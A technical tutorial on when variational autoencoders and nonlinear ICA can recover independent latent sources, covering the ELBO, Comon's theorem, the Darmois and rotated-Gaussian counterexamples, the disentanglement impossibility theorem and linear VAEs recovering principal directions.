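# When a variational autoencoder recovers independent latent sources: identifiability results and their conditions

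## The problem: recovering hidden sources with a variational autoencoder

Blind source separation (BSS) is the task of recovering hidden signals from mixtures of them, without access to the signals themselves and without knowing how the mixing works. The usual illustration is a cocktail party. Several people talk at once, each microphone in the room picks up its own blend of the voices, and someone wants the individual voices back from the recordings alone. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, write the general problem as

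x = f(s), with p(s) = p₁(s₁) · p₂(s₂) · … · p_d(s_d).

Here s is the vector of d hidden sources, x is what the microphones record, and f is the mixing function, which depends on the room's acoustics and on where everybody stands. The product form of p(s) means that the sources are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. The function f is smooth and invertible, so the mixing destroys no information. In machine learning, x is more often an image, and the sources are properties such as the position or size of an object.

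Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a transformation of x whose outputs are independent. Blind source separation (BSS) has the stricter goal of finding the transformation that undoes the mixing function f. The two goals are nearly the same for linear mixtures, but with nonlinear mixtures the outputs can be independent without being the original sources, because a nonlinear mixture of the sources can itself have independent components.

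Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* as an efficient way to fit models with hidden variables to large datasets. They wanted to use the fitted models for tasks such as denoising images or generating new data. A trained VAE assigns values of its hidden variables to every observation, but the original theory doesn't establish whether those values are the true sources. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that the theory covers only the match between the model's distribution over x and the data's. Many different sets of hidden variables can produce the same match.

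### How a VAE works

A VAE models data by first drawing a vector of latents z from a fixed prior distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent. A neural network, the decoder, then maps z to a point f̂(z), and adding Gaussian noise with variance 1/γ² in every direction gives the observation x. The function f̂ is the model's estimate of the mixing function f, and z corresponds to s.

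Fitting this model by maximum likelihood means adjusting the decoder until the observed data have high probability under

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz.

The integral has no closed form because it contains a neural network. The posterior p(z|x), the distribution over latents that could have produced a given x, has no closed form either, since Bayes' rule divides by p(x). Kingma and Welling therefore added a second network, the encoder, which takes x and outputs a mean μₖ(x) and a variance σₖ(x)² for each latent. These define an approximate posterior q(z|x), a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, so under q the latents are uncorrelated given x.

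The diagonal form, which Kingma and Welling called "just a (simplifying) choice", restricts the posteriors the encoder can represent. Suppose x = z₁ + z₂ plus a little noise, and we observe x = 3. If z₁ is large, z₂ must be small, so the two are strongly negatively correlated in the true posterior. A diagonal posterior cannot represent that correlation, whatever means and variances the encoder outputs.

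Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which for a single observation is

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ),

where the expectation runs over z drawn from q(z|x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The first term rewards reconstruction. For a Gaussian decoder it equals −(γ²/2) · E‖x − f̂(z)‖² plus a constant, so the noise variance sets the weight of the squared error against the KL term, as *Unifying Generative Models with Path Integrals* (2026) notes. The second term pulls the encoder's output towards the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior it comes to ½ Σₖ (μₖ² + σₖ² − 1 − log σₖ²), which vanishes when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, that is, when the encoder's output carries no information about x.

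Both terms are easy to estimate. The algorithm draws standard Gaussian noise ε, sets zₖ = μₖ + σₖεₖ, decodes the result, and uses the gradient to update both networks at once. Kingma and Welling found that one noise draw per observation was enough with batches of 100.

A second way of writing the same quantity matters more for source recovery:

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ).

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the ELBO by splitting log p(x) into two terms. For every z, p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z|x), so log p(x) equals the average of log p(x, z) − log p(z|x) over z drawn from q(z|x). Adding and subtracting log q(z|x) inside the average gives the two terms. The first, the average of log p(x, z) − log q(z|x), is the ELBO. The second is the divergence from the approximate posterior q(z|x) to the true posterior p(z|x).

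That divergence is the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. The encoder appears only in the gap, so training it against a fixed decoder just shrinks the gap. Changing the decoder affects both the gap and the log-likelihood. Two decoders can give the data the same likelihood but have different ELBOs if a diagonal Gaussian fits one decoder's posterior better than the other's.

### The Jacobian

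How well a diagonal posterior fits depends on how the observation changes when one source changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Column k of the Jacobian of f describes this change for source k, as the vector of partial derivatives ∂f/∂sₖ. In the cocktail-party example, Gresele and colleagues interpret column k as the influence of speaker k on the recordings.

Polar coordinates make a convenient example with two variables. Let the sources be a radius r > 0 and an angle φ confined to less than a full turn, and let

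x₁ = r cos φ, x₂ = r sin φ.

The column for r is (cos φ, sin φ) and the column for φ is (−r sin φ, r cos φ). Their dot product is zero at every point, so a small change in radius and a small change in angle always move x in perpendicular directions. The columns have lengths 1 and r, and the determinant is r, so the map multiplies the area of a small patch of source space by r. The shear x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂ has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), which meet at 45 degrees. The shear is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere, while the polar map's Jacobian changes from point to point. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires the columns to be orthogonal at every point, so the polar map satisfies it and the shear does not.

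### What counts as recovery

A model is identifiable, in the strict statistical sense, if different parameter values always produce different distributions over the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) illustrate this with coins in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough flips determine it. The model is not identifiable if a computer program instead draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads whenever the number is at least zero, because the chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. No number of flips can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2. A better estimation method would not help, because identifiability is a property of the model.

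Source separation needs a looser definition, because some ambiguities are harmless. Nobody minds if the voices come back in a different order. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, fix three things in advance: a class of mixing functions, a class of independent source distributions, and a group S of changes that count as harmless. The model is identifiable up to S if the following holds for any two mixing functions f and f̂ and any two source distributions from these classes, one for s and one for z:

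if f(s) and f̂(z) have the same distribution, then h = f̂⁻¹ ∘ f belongs to S.

The map h mixes the true sources with the true function and then unmixes the result with the model's function, so it maps the true sources to the recovered ones. The condition has to hold only for source values that actually occur. It also assumes that the true model belongs to the chosen classes and that data are unlimited. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, stress that no finite sample achieves identifiability in this sense.

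The definition has no noise, whereas a VAE decoder does. This makes no difference for the usual Gaussian noise of known variance. Adding the same noise to two different distributions cannot make them equal, so two noisy models produce the same distribution exactly when their noiseless versions do.

Different choices of S give different levels of recovery. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) explains these levels with an electrical circuit. The table below adapts that example to two sources, the ambient temperature T and the current I.

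| Level of recovery | What h may do | Possible output for (T, I) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and order | Reorder the sources and flip signs | (−I, T) |
| Permutation and scaling | Reorder, and multiply each source by a nonzero constant | (0.5 I, −2T) |
| Permutation and elementwise reparameterisation | Reorder, and apply a separate invertible function to each source | (I³, tanh T) |
| Linear or affine mixing | Apply an invertible matrix, and possibly add a constant vector | (T + I, T − 2I + 1) |

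The levels run from strong to weak, except that the last two cannot be ranked against each other. Elementwise reparameterisation can distort each source nonlinearly but does not mix sources, while affine mixing can combine them but adds no nonlinear distortion, so neither level contains the other. Affine recovery does not separate the sources, but it reduces the nonlinear problem to a linear one, which linear ICA can solve if at most one source is Gaussian.

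How much an elementwise distortion matters depends on how the latents are used, as two cases from Xi and Bloem-Reddy show. Some methods for finding causal direction test whether an observed variable is independent of a recovered source. Applying any elementwise function to the sources doesn't change the result, because it preserves independence. Distortion does matter in a popular demonstration with image models, which shifts one latent of an image by a fixed amount and decodes the result to see what changed. Two models that agree only up to elementwise functions will generally produce different pictures, because a step of 0.5 in one model's latent can correspond to a step of a different size in the other's.

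Results for nonlinear mixing usually guarantee recovery only at the elementwise level. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are h₁(s₁) and h₂(s₂) for any functions h₁ and h₂. When h₁ and h₂ are invertible, a model can use these distorted sources and include the inverse distortion in its mixing function. The altered model generates identical data, and if the class contains all smooth invertible functions, its mixing function is still in the class. A linear mixing function can't undo a nonlinear distortion, so the only elementwise ambiguity in linear models is scaling.

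Fixing the source distribution in advance narrows the ambiguity. Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved that a model's remaining ambiguities are exactly the maps that can be written as f̂⁻¹ ∘ f, with f and f̂ both in the mixing class, and that carry one permitted source distribution to another. If only one distribution is permitted, the map must leave it unchanged. This rules out rescaling, because doubling a source with variance 1 gives it variance 4. For a standard Gaussian, it also rules out every elementwise function except a change of sign, because the only continuous invertible functions that map a standard Gaussian onto itself are z and −z. A model that recovered the sources up to order and elementwise functions then recovers them up to order and sign.

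The true sources may not follow the prior. If a true source is uniform and the prior is Gaussian, a VAE can at best return the source transformed to be Gaussian, which is again elementwise recovery. The Gaussian prior's symmetry is a more serious problem. Rotating a vector of independent standard Gaussians leaves its distribution unchanged, and a flexible decoder can undo the rotation, so the latents may be thorough mixtures of the sources while p(x) stays the same. Classical factor analysis has the same problem because it fixes Gaussian factors, which determines their scale but not their rotation, whereas linear ICA allows any non-Gaussian source distributions and determines the rotation but not the scale. Changing the prior does not solve the problem in the nonlinear case, since Khemakhem and colleagues showed that with an unrestricted decoder the model is unidentifiable under every fixed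 prior.

### Measuring recovery

Experiments with known sources mostly report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Khemakhem and colleagues describe the procedure: compute the correlation between every source and every latent, find the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and average. In symbols,

MCC = max over orderings π of (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(sᵢ, z_π(i))|.

Because of the absolute value and the matching, the score does not depend on sign or order, and correlation does not depend on scale. A perfect score of 1 with Pearson correlation therefore corresponds to recovery up to permutation, scaling and a constant shift. For elementwise recovery, Joshi and colleagues recommend Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so is unaffected by any monotone distortion.

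The choice of correlation coefficient matters, and intermediate MCC values are hard to interpret. A model that returns the cube of each standard Gaussian source has separated the sources perfectly, but its Pearson MCC is only 3/√15, about 0.77. A model that returns two sources rotated by 45 degrees, which mixes them as much as a rotation can, still has a Pearson MCC of 1/√2, about 0.71.

A high MCC can mislead. Joshi and colleagues built artificial encoders whose quality they knew in advance and ran the standard metrics on them. When the true factors were strongly correlated, the MCC approached 1 for encoders that still mixed them linearly. It was also 1.0 for an encoder that kept a single factor and discarded the rest, because the MCC is computed only over matched pairs. Small samples inflate it as well. Random noise scored 0.83 when there were as many latents as factors and half as many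 latents as samples. They advise against trusting the score once the number of latents exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. A common benchmark setting, with 64 latents and 500 labelled samples, is already over this limit. Studies in this field usually use independent sources and large synthetic datasets, which avoid the problems with correlated factors and small samples.

### Three separate questions

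When a VAE fails to recover known sources, the MCC alone does not show why. Recovery can fail in three places, and much confusion about VAEs comes from not distinguishing them.

Whether the model is *identifiable* depends only on the classes of mixing functions and source distributions, not on the encoder, the ELBO or the optimiser. If two models produce the same data from differently blended sources, we cannot tell from the data which model is correct.

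*Does maximising the ELBO give the right solution?* A VAE maximises the ELBO, a lower bound on the likelihood, so identifiability alone does not guarantee that training recovers the true sources. If the encoder's family of distributions contains the true posterior, the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood can close. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that maximising the ELBO then recovers, with infinite data, whatever the model's identifiability allows. A diagonal Gaussian family rarely contains the true posterior of a nonlinear decoder, so a gap usually remains, and its size varies from one decoder to another. This variation could push the optimum away from the truth, or it could break a tie between decoders of equal likelihood in favour of the true one. *Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) argues for the second possibility, to explain why VAEs often seem to recover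 nonlinearly mixed sources when maximum likelihood alone cannot.

*Does training reach that solution?* Theorems about the ELBO describe its best possible value, but a training run may not reach it, because it follows noisy gradients from a random start, with finite data and networks of limited size. The analysis by Reizinger and colleagues, for instance, assumes encoder networks that can approximate any function, a decoder with very little noise, and as many latents as observed dimensions. Image models violate the last assumption, since an image has thousands of pixels but usually a few dozen latents at most.

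## Why independence identifies linear mixtures but not nonlinear ones

Independence is almost enough to identify a linear mixture. Suppose x = As, where A is an invertible d × d matrix and the sources are independent and non-constant. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved that A is identifiable up to permutation and scaling if at most one source is Gaussian. Any matrix W that makes the coordinates of Wx independent therefore recovers the sources up to order and scale. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, add that the outputs need only be pairwise independent.

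Zero correlation would not do. Take two sources that are uniform on [−1, 1] and rotate them by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The rotated pair is uncorrelated but dependent. When z₂ is at its maximum of √2, both sources equal 1, so z₁ must be 0. When z₂ is 0, z₁ can lie anywhere between −√2 and √2. Principal component analysis uses only correlations, so it cannot distinguish the rotated pair from the original, but ICA can because it requires full independence.

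If the sources are standard Gaussians, rotating them does not make them dependent. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the rotated pair has the same density and is also independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the problem by counting equations and unknowns. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, and d observed variables have only d(d + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances, while the mixing matrix A has d² unknown entries. With ten variables, that gives 55 equations for 100 unknowns, leaving 45 degrees of freedom, which are the angles of a rotation in ten dimensions.

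### The proof through the Darmois–Skitovich theorem

Comon's proof that Gaussians are the only exception relies on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. Under this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables u₁, …, u_d are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant.

For two variables with finite variances, a short calculation shows why. Let v₁ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ and v₂ = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂, with all four weights nonzero. The characteristic function of a variable u is the average of exp(iωu), as a function of ω. It determines the distribution of u, and for a sum of independent variables it is the product of the separate characteristic functions. Write ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the logarithms of the characteristic functions of u₁ and u₂. If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then near the origin

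ψ₁(a₁ω₁ + b₁ω₂) + ψ₂(a₂ω₁ + b₂ω₂) = (a function of ω₁) + (a function of ω₂).

Differentiating once with respect to ω₁ and once with respect to ω₂ removes the right-hand side and leaves

a₁b₁ ψ₁″(a₁ω₁ + b₁ω₂) = −a₂b₂ ψ₂″(a₂ω₁ + b₂ω₂).

The two arguments can vary separately because v₁ and v₂ are not multiples of each other. Both sides must therefore be constant, so ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic and the corresponding variables are Gaussian. With more variables, the equation allows polynomials of higher degree. Pavan and Miranda rule these out using Marcinkiewicz's theorem that a variable is Gaussian or constant if the logarithm of its characteristic function is a polynomial.

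Comon's theorem can be proved as follows. Let M = WA, so that z = Ms, and suppose the coordinates of z are independent. If column k of M has two or more nonzero entries, source k contributes to at least two independent outputs and must be Gaussian. Every non-Gaussian source therefore has a column with a single nonzero entry. The theorem allows at most one Gaussian source, so at most one column remains. Once sources and outputs are rescaled to variance 1, M is an orthogonal matrix, so this column is orthogonal to all the others. The other d − 1 columns have their nonzero entries in different rows, and the remaining column must be zero in those rows. It therefore also has a single nonzero entry, so M only reorders and rescales the sources.

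By the same argument, if several sources are Gaussian, independence still identifies each non-Gaussian source individually but leaves the Gaussian ones mixed with each other.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a shorter proof for sources with smooth densities, which also shows why Gaussian sources are an exception. The log-density of independent variables is a sum of one-variable functions, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. If s and z = Ms both have independent coordinates and M is orthogonal, then M must turn one diagonal matrix into another. An orthogonal matrix that does this to a diagonal matrix with distinct entries can only reorder coordinates and flip signs. For non-Gaussian sources, the second derivative varies from point to point, so the entries differ at some point. If every source is a standard Gaussian, each source's log-density has second derivative −1 everywhere,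 so the diagonal matrix is minus the identity and every rotation leaves it unchanged.

### The Darmois construction

Nonlinear mixtures have no counterpart to Comon's theorem. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that when the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many ways to unmix the data into independent components. One of their constructions generalises slightly an idea that Darmois had published in 1952. It processes the observed variables one at a time:

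z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)

z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

…

z_d = P(X_d ≤ x_d | X₁ = x₁, …, X_{d−1} = x_{d−1}).

Each output is a percentile. For example, z₂ is the fraction of observations with second coordinate below x₂, among those with the same first coordinate. Percentiles of a continuous variable are uniform on (0, 1), so z₂ is uniform whatever value x₁ takes. It is therefore independent of x₁, and so of z₁. The same reasoning applies to each later output, so all d outputs are independent and uniform.

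The shear x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂ shows how badly this can go. Let both sources be uniform on (0, 1). When x₁ has some value t below 1, s₂ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and t, and the construction gives

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2, z₂ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂).

Slightly different formulas apply when x₁ is above 1. Sources of (0.2, 0.6) produce the observation (0.8, 0.6) and the outputs (0.32, 0.75). The outputs are independent and uniform, like the sources, but the first measures the total of the two sources and the second measures the share of s₂ in that total. Linear ICA would have unmixed these data correctly, but allowing nonlinear unmixing adds a wrong answer that fits just as well.

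Processing the variables in the opposite order recovers the true sources. The percentile of x₂ is s₂, and the percentile of x₁ given x₂ is x₁ − x₂, which is s₁. However, the data don't determine which order to use. As Gresele and colleagues note, the unmixing function has a triangular Jacobian because each output depends only on the variables processed so far. The outputs can match the true sources only if the true mixing has the same triangular form in the order used.

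The first output is a function of x₁ alone, so if independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could count as a source. In the cocktail-party example, the raw recording from one microphone would qualify as one of the voices. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that one can first replace x₁ with almost any function of the data and then apply the construction, so almost any feature can count as an independent component. Assuming non-Gaussian sources doesn't rule out these solutions, because the outputs are uniform and an elementwise function can give each of them any distribution, including that of a true source.

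The construction works on any data with a density, whether or not independent sources generated the data, so finding independent components is no evidence that they did.

The inverse of this map turns uniform latents into data. It sets x₁ to the value at percentile z₁, then sets x₂ to the value at percentile z₂ among observations with that x₁, and so on. A VAE's latents are standard Gaussian, so its decoder must first convert each one to a uniform variable. A decoder flexible enough to represent all these steps can reproduce the data distribution exactly, whether or not its latents are related to the sources.

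### Rotating the sources through Gaussians

Hyvärinen and Pajunen's other construction starts from a correct model, x = f(s), and mixes its sources with a measure-preserving map h, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new latents are z = h(s), and the new mixing function is f̂ = f ∘ h⁻¹, which undoes h and then applies f, so f̂(z) = f(s) = x. The new model matches the data distribution exactly, and its latents have the same distribution as the true sources, but the latents are mixtures of those sources.

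The simplest way to build h uses the rotational symmetry of the Gaussian. Gresele and colleagues credit this version to papers later than 1999. Let Fₖ be the cumulative distribution function of source k, and Φ that of a standard Gaussian. Then:

1. Apply Fₖ to each source, which makes it uniform on (0, 1).
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each result, which makes it standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the vector of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix R.
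4. Apply Φ and then Fₖ⁻¹ to each coordinate, which restores the original distributions.

The full map is h = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F. Only the rotation R mixes the sources, and it acts on standard Gaussian variables, whose joint distribution does not change under rotation.

If two sources are uniform on (0, 1), F leaves them unchanged. The source values (0.9, 0.5) become the Gaussian values (1.28, 0), because 90% of a standard Gaussian lies below 1.28 and half lies below 0. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91). About 82% of a standard Gaussian lies below 0.91, so the latents are (0.82, 0.82).

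| True sources | As Gaussians | After rotation | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1.28, −1.28) | (1.81, 0) | (0.97, 0.50) |

When s₁ stays at 0.9 and s₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the first latent falls from 0.82 to 0.50 and the second rises from 0.82 to 0.97. Changing one source changes both latents, even though the latents are independent and uniform over the whole dataset.

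This example also shows why independence can identify linear mixtures. Rotating the uniform sources would turn their square into a diamond, where the value of one coordinate limits the range of the other, and linear ICA detects this dependence. The map h avoids it by transforming the sources to Gaussians before the rotation and back to uniform variables afterwards, but these transformations make h nonlinear. If f is linear, f ∘ h⁻¹ is therefore nonlinear, and a model restricted to linear mixing cannot contain it. Gaussian sources don't need these transformations, so h is an ordinary rotation and f ∘ h⁻¹ stays in the linear class. Non-Gaussianity therefore helps in the linear case only because the class of mixing functions is so small. Once the class contains every smooth invertible function, it contains f ∘ h⁻¹ for every source distribution.

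The rotation angle can take any value, so a continuous path of equally good models runs from the true one to thoroughly mixed ones. The angle can even vary smoothly with distance from the origin, since rotating each circle by its own angle also preserves a Gaussian. The likelihood is constant along any such path, so following its gradient does not lead a method back towards the true model.

In a VAE with Gaussian sources and a standard Gaussian prior, all the elementwise steps cancel and h equals R, the rotation familiar from factor analysis. The four steps also show why switching to another factorised prior does not make the sources identifiable when the decoder is unrestricted.

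### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

In the late 2010s, many researchers were training VAEs to produce *disentangled* representations of images. The term has no single agreed definition, but it usually means that changing one underlying factor, such as an object's size, should change only one coordinate of the representation. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models to test such methods and proved that no method can achieve this goal for arbitrary data.

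Their theorem concerns d > 1 latents z with any density of the form p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d). It guarantees infinitely many invertible maps h, from the set of possible latent values to itself, with two properties:

- h(z) has the same distribution as z;
- ∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero for every i and j, at almost every point.

The nonzero derivatives mean that every new latent responds to every old one, which the paper calls *completely entangled*.

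The proof uses the four-step rotation above with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. Locatello and colleagues build one by choosing a number α between 0 and 0.5, forming the unit vector v with first entry √α and all other entries √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), and setting R = I − 2vvᵀ. This R is a reflection rather than a rotation, but it also preserves a standard Gaussian. Every other step acts on one coordinate at a time, so ∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ is Rᵢⱼ multiplied by a nonzero factor and is therefore never zero. Each value of α gives a different h.

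Suppose some method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of data generated from z. The same data could have come from the latents ẑ = h(z), with each observation generated from h⁻¹(ẑ), and relative to ẑ the method's representation is completely entangled. The method's only input is x, which has the same distribution in both cases, so the method must fail in at least one of them, however much data it has. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as nearest neighbours converges to the right answer as the data grow.

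ICA researchers had known essentially this result for two decades, and Locatello and colleagues call it "perhaps unsurprising". They present one part as new, an explicit construction that produces latents entangled in every coordinate for any factorised distribution. The Darmois construction does not do this, because it is triangular and so some of its outputs do not depend on every observed variable. The theorem covers only factorised priors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for others.

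The argument also assumes that f ∘ h⁻¹, the function through which the alternative model generates x, is as admissible as f. This is true when the mixing is unrestricted. If the true mixing functions all belong to a narrower class, f ∘ h⁻¹ may fall outside it, and then the theorem gives no counterexample. Comon's theorem describes one such class. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have exploitable structure, and conclude that success requires *inductive biases*, built-in preferences for some solutions over others, in both the method and the data. The method has to prefer one solution, and the data have to be of the kind for which that solution is correct. For example, a method that always prefers the simplest decoder will recover the sources only if the true mixing is simpler than all of its scrambled versions.

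The theorem therefore rules out a method that works on all data, but not one that works on a particular kind. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* also allows that some models may naturally converge to the true factors.

### What follows for maximum likelihood

Exact maximum likelihood with a flexible decoder cannot identify the true sources. The true decoder f and its scrambled version f ∘ h⁻¹ give the same log p(x) for every observation, with or without the same Gaussian noise added to both. If f maximises the likelihood, so does every such scrambled version. Recovering the sources therefore requires a restriction on the mixing or the sources, or a bias in the training objective.

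Restricting the mixing function can remove f ∘ h⁻¹ from the model class. Requiring the function to be linear does this when the sources are non-Gaussian. Buchholz and colleagues mention a slightly larger identifiable class, in which each sensor applies its own nonlinear distortion to a linear mixture. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) instead restricts the mixing function's Jacobian, partly to exclude the Darmois and rotated-Gaussian solutions.

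Restricting the sources helps only when combined with a limited class of mixing functions, as in linear ICA, or with further observations. Even fixing the sources' distribution does not help if the mixing is unrestricted. Suppose each data point carries one of two labels, and two Gaussian sources have variances (1, 1) under the first label and (1, 4) under the second. A 45-degree rotation preserves the distribution under the first label, but under the second it produces latents with a covariance of −1.5, so they are no longer independent. This rules out the rotation, because a false solution has to keep the latents independent under both labels. Time series help in a similar way, because the counterexamples are built for separate draws and do not account for how each source depends on its own past.

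A VAE with an unrestricted decoder and no labels has neither kind of restriction, but it maximises the ELBO instead of the exact likelihood. Any difference in the ELBO between f and f ∘ h⁻¹ must come from the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood, which depends on how well a diagonal Gaussian fits each decoder's posterior.

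## What a linear VAE recovers: principal directions

When the decoder is linear, the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood has an exact formula. It is then possible to work out which decoder maximises the ELBO and to compare its latents with the true sources. The model is

x = Wz + b + noise,

with d independent standard Gaussian latents, n ≥ d observed variables, and Gaussian noise of variance ν = 1/γ² in every direction. Its maximum-likelihood solution dates from 1999, when Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, used it to give principal component analysis (PCA) a probability model. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. These are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction.

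### The free rotation in probabilistic PCA

Under this model the data are Gaussian with covariance WWᵀ + νI. Tipping and Bishop showed that the likelihood is highest when

W = U (Λ − νI)^½ R.

The columns of U are the d leading eigenvectors of the data covariance, Λ is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, and R is any orthogonal matrix. If the noise variance is also fitted, its best value is the average of the remaining n − d eigenvalues.

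R cancels in WWᵀ, so the likelihood does not depend on it. This is the rotation problem of factor analysis, and more data do not solve it. Datta and Chakrabarty (2023), in *On the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the estimates converge to the truth, but only if matrices that differ by a rotation are treated as equivalent. Solving the problem requires an assumption about the latents or W that a rotation would violate, as *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) points out.

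Tipping and Bishop mostly wanted to compress and predict data, and R is irrelevant to both, so they suggest setting it to the identity. An iterative fit ends at an arbitrary R, which one can undo by computing the eigenvectors of WᵀW.

### How a diagonal posterior removes the rotation

The posterior over the latents is also Gaussian. Its covariance is νM⁻¹, where M = WᵀW + νI, and at the maximum-likelihood solution M = RᵀΛR. With two latents and a rotation by an angle θ, the off-diagonal entry of M is, up to sign,

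(λ₁ − λ₂) sin θ cos θ.

If the eigenvalues differ, this is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and those rotations just swap the latents or flip their signs. The same holds in any dimension, because an orthogonal matrix that keeps a diagonal matrix with distinct entries diagonal must be a signed permutation.

A linear VAE fits this model with an encoder whose mean is a linear function of x and whose diagonal covariance is the same for every x. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the maximum ELBO equals the maximum likelihood. The ELBO reaches this value at R = I, where the true posterior covariance is diagonal. When the eigenvalues are distinct, the encoder cannot match the posterior at any R that is not a signed permutation, so the ELBO stays below the likelihood. The optimal decoder's columns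 are therefore the principal directions, each scaled by √(λₖ − ν). Allen (2026) restates this result in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* by saying that the optimal decoder is unique up to permutation and sign.

For any W, the best encoder gets the posterior mean exactly right, and Lucas and colleagues found that the remaining gap is

½ (Σₖ log Mₖₖ − log det M).

By Hadamard's inequality, the product of a positive definite matrix's diagonal entries is at least its determinant, with equality only when the matrix is diagonal. The gap therefore vanishes exactly when the columns of W are orthogonal. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2017) had already used this inequality in *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* to prove that a diagonal encoder covariance reduces the rotated solutions to permutations. Their result holds for any encoder family that includes the affine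 functions. It leaves a separate, equally good optimum for each ordering of the latents, and there are 3,628,800 orderings when ten latents fit ten directions.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, explain the effect through the noise that the encoder adds to the latents. If a decoder has two columns, (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3, then independent noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂² adds 50σ₁² + 3σ₂² to the expected squared reconstruction error. When the variances are small, the KL term depends on them almost entirely through the product σ₁σ₂. With that product fixed at 1, the added error is smallest when the first latent gets much less noise than the second, and its minimum is 2√(50 · 3), or about 24.5.

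If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation, the decoder can produce the same outputs as before, but the squared column lengths become 30.5 and 22.5 and the minimum error rises to 52.4. The minimum error is always twice the product of the column lengths. That product is smallest when the columns are orthogonal, which here would reduce the minimum error to 23.2.

Training can reach this optimum. If the columns of W are not orthogonal, a small rotation towards orthogonality leaves the likelihood unchanged and shrinks the gap between it and the ELBO. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood itself. When they trained linear VAEs with the exact ELBO on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the final ELBO was practically indistinguishable from the maximum likelihood. In a separate comparison, training with the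 usual random noise draws was slower and ended at an ELBO of 939.3, compared with 950.7 with exact gradients. Allen trained linear VAEs with diagonal and with full posterior covariances on Gaussian data. Both fitted the data, but only the diagonal version aligned its latents with the principal directions, and this alignment made learning noticeably slower.

### When eigenvalues coincide

If λ₁ = λ₂, the off-diagonal entry above is zero at every angle. The posterior then stays diagonal however those two latents are rotated, so the ELBO is the same for every such rotation. Latents with other eigenvalues remain fixed. If all the eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the latents leaves the ELBO unchanged. Even with no mixing (x = s), a linear VAE may return any rotation of the sources if they have equal variance.

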